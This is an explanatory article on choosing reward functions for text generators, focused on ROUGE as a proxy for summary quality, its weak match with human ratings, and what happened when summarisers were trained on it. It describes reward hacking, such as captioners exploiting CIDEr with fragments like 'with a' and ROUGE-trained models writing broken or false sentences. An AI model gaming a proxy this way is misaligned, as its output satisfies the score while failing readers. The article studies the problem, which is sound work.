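# Choosing reward functions for text generation: ROUGE as a proxy and the problem of specifying rewards

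## What does it mean to choose a reward for a text generator?

A reward function for a text generator is a rule that assigns a number to every text the generator might produce. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a system by scoring what it tries, then changes the generator so that its texts score higher on average. The developers of a program that summarises news articles have to choose this rule. They might count the words a summary shares with one that a journalist wrote, or use a second program that predicts which summaries readers will prefer. Around 2015, researchers began to train neural networks for text in this way, at first using the automatic metrics they already used to grade outputs. The best known of these for summaries is ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference, which is a text, usually written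 by a person, used as the standard of comparison.

### Next-word training and what it misses

A text generator produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the input and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The generator is therefore a policy, which is a rule $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that gives each possible output $y$ a probability, given the input $x$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

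The standard way to train such a model needs no reward at all. Given an article $x$ and a reference summary with words $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the model receives the correct beginning of the summary, and training raises the probability of the correct next word. Researchers call this teacher forcing, or cross-entropy training, after the loss it uses.

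In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues identified two faults in training a model to predict the next word. They called the first exposure bias. During training the model continues only correct beginnings, but in use it has to continue its own words. After one odd choice, it has to continue a beginning unlike any in the training data, which makes further errors more likely, so errors accumulate as the text goes on.

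One remedy for exposure bias was to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target. This can teach the model to repeat words. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the next target is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice. When Ranzato and colleagues tested this remedy, it raised the score on German-English translation from 17.74 to 20.12 but lowered the score on headline-style summarisation from 13.01 to 12.18. These results don't show that fixing exposure bias alone makes summaries better, though the mismatch it describes is real.

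The other fault is that the loss works word by word, whereas people and metrics judge the whole text. An article has many good summaries, but the loss compares each position with one particular reference, so a summary with the right facts in a different order can have a high loss at nearly every position. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) pointed out in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* that ROUGE allows some of this flexibility and the next-word loss allows none. Ordinary neural-network training can't use the metric directly, because it needs a smooth loss, one that changes slightly when the parameters change slightly, and a count of matching words changes in jumps.

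### Generation as a single decision

Reinforcement learning avoids the obstacle. The simplest setup treats the whole output as one action. The policy receives an input $x$, produces an output $y$, and gets a reward $r(x,y)$. Decision theorists call this a contextual bandit, and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) describes language models this way. Earlier papers treated each word as a separate action and gave the reward after the last one. When the finished text gets a single score, both descriptions lead to the same training rule.

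The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which for one input is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since it runs over every possible text. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest, is easier to handle. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and therefore

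$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts that the policy itself produces, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. The trainer samples a summary, scores it, finds the parameter change that would make that summary more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the score. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and the policy-gradient methods used to train language models today build on it.

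The derivation never differentiates $r$. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it can come from a word count, a spelling checker, a second neural network or a human rater. Because the samples come from the policy, the model also trains on prefixes it generated itself, which addresses exposure bias.

The method assigns credit coarsely, because every word in a sampled summary receives the same multiplier, whether it earned the score or was a mistake that the rest of the summary outweighed. The useful words separate from the rest only over many samples. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the later development of these algorithms to this coarse credit and the noise that comes with it.

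Training also cannot start from a random policy. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, there are $10^{40}$ sequences of ten words, and a random policy will almost never produce one that deserves a reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in reasonable time, and their own method started from a model already trained with cross-entropy. Since then, researchers have used rewards mainly to adjust models that can already write.

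### Scoring against a baseline

Word-overlap scores are never negative. With the bare formula above, a summary that scores 0.50 becomes likelier, and so does one that scores 0.35, only somewhat less. The difference between them matters, but it takes many samples to show. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and use $r(x,y) - b$ as the multiplier. This leaves the expected gradient alone, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled text, because

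$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline changes only the noise. A good baseline is close to the expected score for that input, so subtracting it leaves only the difference between the actual and expected scores.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) takes the baseline from the model itself. For each input, the model produces a greedy text, choosing the most probable word at every step, and a randomly sampled text. The greedy text's score is the baseline. Suppose the greedy summary of an article scores 0.40 and a sampled summary scores 0.50. The multiplier is then the difference, 0.10, and training makes the sampled summary's words more likely in proportion to it. A sample that scored 0.35 would have a multiplier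 of −0.05, and its words would become less likely.

On a standard set of photographs, REINFORCE alone averaged 110.4 on the captioning metric CIDEr. Using a separate learned predictor of the reward as the baseline raised this to 113.2, and using the self-critical baseline raised it to 113.8. Most of the gain came from having a good baseline at all. Paulus and colleagues applied the self-critical method to long summaries, and many later summarisation papers kept it.

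Other baselines can replace the greedy text. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, reported that a different baseline improved performance without extra computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, has the policy produce a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 in that paper. Each output's multiplier is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

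Suppose four summaries of one article score 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives multipliers of roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each output with the average of the others. Here the best summary scores 0.20 above the average of the other three, and three quarters of that is 0.15, the amount by which it exceeds the group mean.

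Because of the division, four summaries with scores of 0.43, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46 receive exactly the same multipliers as the four above, although their scores differ by only a tenth as much. If gaps of 0.01 in the metric are mostly noise, GRPO magnifies that noise. Right-or-wrong rewards have a different problem. When all outputs in a group are right, or all are wrong, every multiplier is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick report that this happened in 44 per cent of groups on a large set of mathematics problems, with eight outputs per problem.

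GRPO became popular partly because it takes less computation than the older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO limits how much the policy can change at each update and uses a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict rewards. GRPO drops that network. It was built for problems with checkable answers, but its formula doesn't require them. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to open-ended questions, with ROUGE among the rewards.

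### Staying close to the starting model

Most of these systems add one more term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and a KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted the penalty from each score and so trained on a modified reward,

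$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a summary scores 0.50, but the policy now gives it ten times the probability that the starting model did. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 and the summary earns 0.27.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the term, including that it keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward is a valid guide. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's estimate that a passage sounded like a positive product review. They wrote that maximising this reward without a constraint would produce incoherent text. When they applied the constraint, looser settings gave higher rewards but less natural samples.

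The mathematics says what the penalty does at the optimum. The best policy under the modified reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as tilting the starting model towards high-reward outputs. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an extra 0.10 of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7. With $\beta$ at 0.05 the factor is about 7.4. An output that the starting model almost never produces will stay rare unless its reward is very high.

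GRPO usually includes the penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of deducting it from the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that this gives a gradient that does not match the intended penalty. In their mathematics experiments, versions with the correct gradient performed better, including on science questions outside the training material.

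Researchers also disagree about whether to use the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that got better results without it, while *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) says removing it is often unwise, because unconstrained training tends to end in meaningless output. The answer probably depends on the reward, since a word-overlap score is much easier to exploit than an exact check of a numerical answer.

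### Why summarisation is the main test case

Much of the research on choosing rewards concerns summaries. The task has large collections of references and an established metric, and yet no single correct answer. Three datasets recur:

- CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with short highlights. The version that Paulus and colleagues used has 287,113 training examples, and after trimming, the average article runs to 632 tokens and the average summary to 53.
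- XSum pairs BBC articles with a summary of a single sentence.
- Reddit TL;DR takes posts from the discussion site Reddit, with summaries by the people who posted them.

The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the wording of their articles, which favours extractive summaries, ones that copy sentences from the source. XSum's single-sentence references favour abstractive summaries, which express the content in new words. The same metric can therefore reward a model for copying on one dataset and for rewording on the other.

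### The number and the intention

The true objective is what a designer wants from a summary, whether or not anyone can compute it. For example, the designer might want a busy reader to learn the main points and form no false beliefs. A proxy is a score that a computer can produce in place of the true objective. The training procedure above works only to raise the proxy, so if the proxy leaves out something the designer wants, no later step corrects the omission.

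Rennie and colleagues show this especially clearly in their captioning experiments, where they trained the same model on four different rewards. All four are automatic metrics that compare a caption with captions that people wrote. The first row of the table gives the scores after next-word training, and the other rows give the change from those scores under each reward.

| Reward in training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
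|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scores) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

For each metric, the model trained on it scored highest. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three metrics, but training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points and lowered the other three. All four metrics are meant to measure caption quality, and a designer who looked only at the METEOR scores would have judged the METEOR-trained model the best.

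Small details of a reward matter as much as the choice of metric. In early runs that optimized CIDEr, trivial fragments such as "with a" accounted for most of the gains, even though that version of the metric already had safeguards against such tricks. The researchers wanted complete sentences, but the score ignored the marker that ends a sentence, so it did not penalize unfinished captions. The fragments went away once the researchers counted the marker as a word.

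Reward specification is the task of writing or learning a reward that, when maximised, produces what the designer wants. The reward here means the full quantity that training maximises, including any penalties. In some tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked their human judges only about style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the starting model supplied part of their specification. Other designers change $r$ itself and leave the training rule as it is. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) kept the self-critical gradient and introduced new scores for important content and logical support.

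A learned reward is still a proxy. A reward model is trained on human judgements, but like ROUGE, it takes in a text and returns a number. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that research on metrics and research on reward models keep running into the same difficulties because they are doing the same job.

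## What does ROUGE measure, and how well does it match human judgement?

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a cheap substitute for human graders. At the time, research groups entered their summarisers in a regular competition, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), where assessors graded the results by hand. Lin and Eduard Hovy had examined the 2001 grades in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* and found that the assessors often disagreed. They concluded that each text needed more reference summaries. They also tried counting the word sequences that a system's summary shared with human ones, an idea from the machine translation metric BLEU. The counts correlated encouragingly with the human grades.

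Lin designed ROUGE to compare finished systems, preferably with several references for each text. About a decade later, researchers began using it as a reward, often with a single reference.

### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Let $m$ be the number of n-grams that a summary shares with the reference, where a repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. If the summary has $c$ n-grams and the reference has $r$, then

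$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the summary's n-grams that appear in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the summary. $F_1$ combines them and is high only when both are high. ROUGE began as a recall measure, but papers on neural summarisers usually report $F_1$.

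ROUGE-L replaces the n-gram count with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. $c$ and $r$ are the word counts of the two texts.

BLEU uses precision only. It takes the precision $p_n$ for n-grams of one to four words and combines them as

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

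where $c$ and $r$ are again word counts. The first factor is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could get high precision by writing a few safe words and stopping. Recall has the opposite weakness, because a system can raise it by writing more.

Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on Monday". The table shows how two possible summaries score against it, with $F_1$ in the ROUGE columns.

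| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the court accepted the appeal on Monday | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| judges turned down the appeal | Yes | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |

The false summary differs from the reference in one word, so it shares six of seven words, in the same order, and four of six word pairs. The true summary has five words and shares only "the appeal" with the seven-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 is $2 \times 2 / (5+7) = 0.33$. Its BLEU is zero because no three-word sequence matches.

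If a model trained by the self-critical method has the true summary as its greedy output and samples the false one, the multiplier with ROUGE-1 as the reward is about 0.52, so training makes the false sentence more likely. The calculation doesn't use the article, so a claim that contradicts it lowers the score only through words that don't match the reference.

ROUGE-L can also be calculated in different ways, so two teams that both report training on it may have used different rewards. A program may first reduce words to their stems, so that "rejected" matches "rejecting", or drop common words such as "the". According to Galileo's *ROUGE Metric*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, Grusky's "Rogue Scores" (2023) audited 2,834 papers that used ROUGE and found that only 5 per cent listed their settings. It also found that 76 per cent of the papers that cited a ROUGE software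 package cited one with scoring errors.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

One invented example can't show how often ROUGE goes wrong. Researchers measure that by collecting human ratings of many summaries and calculating how strongly ROUGE scores correlate with the ratings. The two common ways to calculate this can give very different answers.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out both. Suppose $N$ systems each summarise the same $M$ articles. Let $x_i^j$ be the metric's score for system $i$ on article $j$, and let $z_i^j$ be the human score. The system-level correlation averages over articles first:

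$$r_{\text{SYS}} = \text{Corr}\Big(\Big\{\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j x_i^j,\ \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j z_i^j\Big)\Big\}_{i=1}^{N}\Big).$$

The summary-level correlation compares the summaries of each article and averages afterwards:

$$r_{\text{SUM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{Corr}\Big(\big\{(x_i^j,\, z_i^j)\big\}_{i=1}^{N}\Big).$$

ROUGE can rank two systems correctly even when it misranks many of their individual summaries. For example, readers might prefer system A's summary to system B's for each of 100 articles, while ROUGE scores A's summary higher for 60 articles and B's higher for 40, always by the same margin. A still has the higher average score, so ROUGE ranks the systems correctly despite misranking the summaries of 40 articles. On one set of news summaries with expert ratings, Deutsch and colleagues estimated the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgement at about 0.6 for systems and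 0.3 for individual summaries.

Training depends on the summary-level correlation with human judgement, because the self-critical method and GRPO both compare summaries of the same article. If ROUGE ranks those summaries in the wrong order, the update pushes the model towards the worse ones, even if ROUGE ranks whole systems well.

A weak summary-level correlation need not ruin training. Random errors mostly just slow learning, because they average out over many samples, as they do over many articles. A consistent bias towards one kind of text remains however many samples are used. If ROUGE regularly overrates long summaries, for instance, each round of training pushes the policy towards longer summaries.

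### Which summaries did people think were good?

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested the assumption that a summary with a high ROUGE score is one that people would call good. The study used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Four of the five came from neural systems, and the fifth was the dataset's reference summary. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a scale from −1 to 1.

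The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article. For each metric, they measured precision, the share of summaries it classified as good that met this definition, and recall, the share of good summaries that it classified as good. The table gives these results with two correlation measures. Spearman's correlation compares rank orders, and Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line.

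| Metric | Spearman | Pearson | Precision on good summaries | Recall on good summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.390 | 0.426 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.311 | 0.307 | 0.409 | 0.446 |
| METEOR | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| InferSent similarity | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.460 |
| BERT similarity | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.440 | 0.484 |

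The metrics in the last two rows use neural networks to turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. They did slightly better than word counting, but every metric in the table scored below 0.5 on both precision and recall.

The three ROUGE variants had a precision of 39 to 41 per cent, but choosing summaries at random could do about as well. Ties aside, at most two of an article's five summaries can count as good, so a random pick would be right up to 40 per cent of the time. The positive correlations show that ROUGE carries some information about quality, but it seems to help little in identifying the best summaries. Böhm and colleagues also found that summaries with the highest possible human rating had average ROUGE-2 scores similar to those of lower-rated summaries.

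One of the five summaries was the reference itself, which any overlap metric gives a perfect score. The results therefore depend partly on how much the crowd workers liked the references. References in this dataset can be poor, which lowers the correlations. This is a fair part of the test, because a model trained on ROUGE learns from those same references.

### What later studies found

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, reported results more favourable to ROUGE. They collected summaries written by 25 strong systems for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. For ranking individual summaries, the ROUGE metrics outperformed every alternative tested, including several that use neural networks to compare meanings. For extractive summaries, most metrics were better at ranking summaries than at ranking systems, the reverse of the usual pattern. MoverScore,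 one of the neural metrics, had a correlation with human judgement of only 0.05 for extractive systems but 0.74 for their individual summaries.

However, their human score measured how much of the reference's content a summary recovered, not its overall quality. The researchers broke each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which of them a reader could infer from the summary. One reference about a football match yielded 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich won on Tuesday", and a system's summary contained seven of them. Adding a false or clumsy sentence to a summary would not lower its score. ROUGE counts words to estimate something close to this overlap in content, so I would expect it to match the human score well even if readers disliked the summaries.

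In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. Instead of one overall rating, the experts gave separate ratings for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of systems with those from automatic metrics, using 11 reference summaries per article. The table gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

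| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Length alone | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

ROUGE-L, a common choice of reward, had almost no correlation with coherence. Summary length correlated more strongly with consistency ratings than ROUGE-L or BLEU did. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correlated fairly well with consistency, which is surprising because they don't use the source article. This may be because systems that copy from the article tend to make few factual errors and also match references that stay close to its wording. The average length of the passages a system copied had a correlation of 0.65 with consistency.

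These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 systems. Deutsch and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between ROUGE-2 and the relevance ratings in this dataset. This means ROUGE-2 could put anywhere from 9 to 54 per cent of system pairs in the wrong order, though they thought the extremes unlikely.

The same team then tested how well ROUGE compares systems with similar scores (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*). They surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a 100-point scale. Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had correlations of 0.45 with the SummEval ratings and 0.73 with the ratings from Bhandari and colleagues. For pairs within 0.5 points of each other, the correlations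 fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Most of the agreement came from pairs that were easy to rank because their scores differed by five or ten points.

That estimate rests on few comparisons, since only about a fifth of the 120 system pairs in SummEval were that close. The human ratings may also be too noisy to separate such similar systems. The estimate is based on averages over thousands of articles, so it doesn't directly give an error rate for training. Still, a policy's samples for one article usually resemble each other, so training depends on comparing similar summaries correctly.

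These studies used systems built by 2020, so their exact figures may not hold for current models. Studies in other settings also found poor agreement between automatic metrics and human judgement. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reported weak correlations between ROUGE and human ratings of neural systems. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) reported that, for summaries combining several medical studies, automatic metrics often ranked systems in roughly the opposite order to people.

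Human ratings are also a proxy for whether a summary helps anyone. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on text generation, wrote in *why is rouge so popular* (2022) that he knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts real-world usefulness, and that it had been a poor predictor in a student project.

### Length and the single reference

$F_1$ is meant to stop a summariser from gaining by writing more, but it does so only in part. Suppose a summary has $m$ matching words, and a new sentence adds $k$ words, of which $a$ match words in the reference that had no match before. The score rises when

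$$\frac{2(m+a)}{c+k+r} > \frac{2m}{c+r}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{a}{k} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

When a summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.40, a typical level on CNN/Daily Mail, adding a sentence raises the score if more than 20 per cent of the sentence's words match reference words that the summary hasn't already matched. A 20-word sentence needs at least five such matches, and common words such as "the" and "in" can supply some of them. The sentence can therefore be much less relevant than the rest of the summary and still raise the score. The gains stop once few unmatched words remain in the reference.

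This account fits a finding by Sun and colleagues (2019), cited by Böhm and colleagues, that longer summaries get higher ROUGE $F_1$ scores in the range from 50 to 110 tokens. It also fits an experiment by Böhm and colleagues, in which five readers rated three extractive systems' summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The system with the longest summaries, at 94.5 tokens on average, had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 41.5, and the lowest human rating, 1.66. The best-rated system, which had learned from a reward based on human ratings, averaged 85.6 tokens, with a ROUGE-1 score of 39.6 and a rating of 2.52. The third system averaged 83.4 tokens, with a ROUGE-1 score of 40.0 and a rating of 2.27.

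Böhm and colleagues attribute the high ROUGE score to length. Length alone probably doesn't explain the low ratings, because four of the 30 summaries from the system that wrote the longest ones also contained redundant sentences, and readers gave those four an average of only 1.2.

Using a single reference adds a different kind of error, because the score depends on one writer's choice of words and facts. In the court example, adding a second reference that reads "the judges turned down the appeal" would raise the true summary's best ROUGE-1 score from 0.33 to 0.91, just above the false summary's 0.86. If the program averages the scores for the two references instead of taking the higher one, the false summary still scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.62. More references reduce the penalty for rewording, but they don't enable ROUGE to detect false statements.

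According to Fabbri and colleagues, Lin found in early tests that using several references improved ROUGE's correlation with human judgement, though he considered one sufficient. Galileo reports that Casola and colleagues (2025) found ROUGE needs five to ten references to give results as stable as BERTScore gives with one. BERTScore uses a neural network to match words by their meaning in context. CNN/Daily Mail supplies only one reference per article, and that reference can be bad. One that Fabbri and colleagues reproduce ends with the words "click here for the latest manchester united news", and experts gave it 2.3 out of 5 for relevance and 2.0 for consistency. A model trained on ROUGE against this reference would earn a higher reward for including those words.

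### A good metric can be a poor reward

Böhm and colleagues argue that evaluation metrics and training rewards should meet different requirements. A metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality, for both extractive and abstractive summaries and across different kinds of text. A reward can be designed for one task, and it mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones.

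Suppose five summaries, A to E, are ordered from best to worst. A metric that ranks them B, A, C, D, E has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the true order but puts the second-best summary first. Another that ranks them A, E, D, C, B has a correlation of zero but puts the best summary first, so it would be better for choosing a single summary to publish.

This argument has a limit, because policy-gradient training uses every sample. In the example, a reward that ranks E, the worst summary, second would make E more likely whenever A was not among the samples. Early in training, a weak model may produce nothing as good as A, so it needs a reward that can distinguish mediocre summaries from bad ones. As the policy improves, the top of the ranking matters more. ROUGE is poorly suited to this later stage, because it succeeds mostly when summaries differ greatly in quality and is poor at identifying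 the ones people like best.

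## What happened when summarisers were trained on ROUGE?

Training a summariser on ROUGE nearly always raised its ROUGE score, but whether readers liked the summaries better depended on what the model could change. Models that wrote word by word could learn to produce broken sentences, while those that only copied sentences kept the article's grammar. People sometimes preferred the copied summaries to those of rival systems.

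### The first experiments

Ranzato and colleagues needed to move from next-word training to REINFORCE without starting from a random policy. Their method, MIXER, makes the change gradually, working backwards from the end of the text. For a 15-word headline, the model first trains only on next-word prediction. It then still learns the first 12 words from the reference but writes the last three itself, and REINFORCE trains it on those three using the finished headline's score. In the next stage, the model learns nine words from the reference and writes six, and so on until REINFORCE trains the whole headline.

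The summarisation task was to generate a news article's headline from its first sentence, with 179,414 training pairs. The reward was ROUGE-2 recall. MIXER raised the ROUGE-2 score from 13.01 to 16.22. With BLEU as the reward, it raised the BLEU score from 17.74 to 20.73 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captioning.

The researchers also trained a headline model on BLEU and scored both headline models on both metrics.

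| Training of the headline model | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER with ROUGE-2 reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER with BLEU reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Training on BLEU raised both scores, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU by more than two points, probably because a recall reward does not penalise extra words, whereas BLEU measures precision. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that a model should be trained on the metric used to evaluate it. The table is equally consistent with part of each gain coming from fitting the metric rather than from writing better headlines.

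The study compared the systems by automatic scores and printed a few sample headlines. For one, the source sentence reports a warning that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical measures. MIXER's headline begins "greece does not take radical measures", which turns the condition into a fact. The example shows that a model with a much better average score could still make this error, but not that the reward caused it, since the other systems' headlines for this sentence were also poor.

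### Google's translation system

A year later, researchers at Google tried an overlap reward on a far larger model and asked people to judge the result. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a translator trained on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. BLEU suits whole collections better than single sentences, because it gives a sentence zero if no four-word sequence matches. The researchers therefore rewarded each sentence with a variant called GLEU, which counts matching sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. They also kept a small amount of next-word training to stabilise learning.

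The reward raised the average BLEU score of single models from 38.95 to 39.92 on English–French, but the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on English–German. The researchers then combined eight English–French models and had people who knew both languages rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English–French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
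| Neural, before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human rating did not rise. The researchers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was too small for raters to notice, or BLEU doesn't match what people value. The figures in the table make the second reason plausible. Moving from the phrase-based system to the first neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would raise the human rating by about 0.14, and the experiment can't rule out a real improvement of that size. Still, the gain in BLEU alone didn't prove that the translator was better. Google left reward training out of its experiments on production data.

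Part of the BLEU gain could also be achieved without reward training, by adjusting how the translator searched for its output. It used beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once and picks the best finished one. Adjusting the search to stop favouring short or incomplete translations raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 31.4 without reward training, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 with it. This reduced the advantage of reward training from 1.7 points to 0.8, probably because reward training and the search adjustments corrected some of the same faults.

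### High scores and broken sentences

Paulus and colleagues extended reward training to summaries of several sentences and ran the clearest test of how training on ROUGE affects what a model writes. They first trained a network on CNN/Daily Mail with the next-word loss. They then trained one version of it on ROUGE-L alone, using the self-critical method, and another on a mixture of ROUGE-L and the next-word loss. For each of 100 randomly chosen test articles, five crowd workers saw the article with the reference and the models' summaries unlabelled, and scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

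| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst human ratings. Its readability fell by more than two and a half points. Its relevance also fell, even though word overlap should track relevance better than other qualities. The three models shared an architecture, a dataset and a starting point, so the difference in training probably explains these results.

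One of the test articles was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start a race in Bahrain. The reward-only summary begins with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with "In" and "And" as separate sentences. It also wrongly states that Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg in Bahrain. The words about Lewis Hamilton still match the reference, which uses almost the same ones. This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the next-word model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

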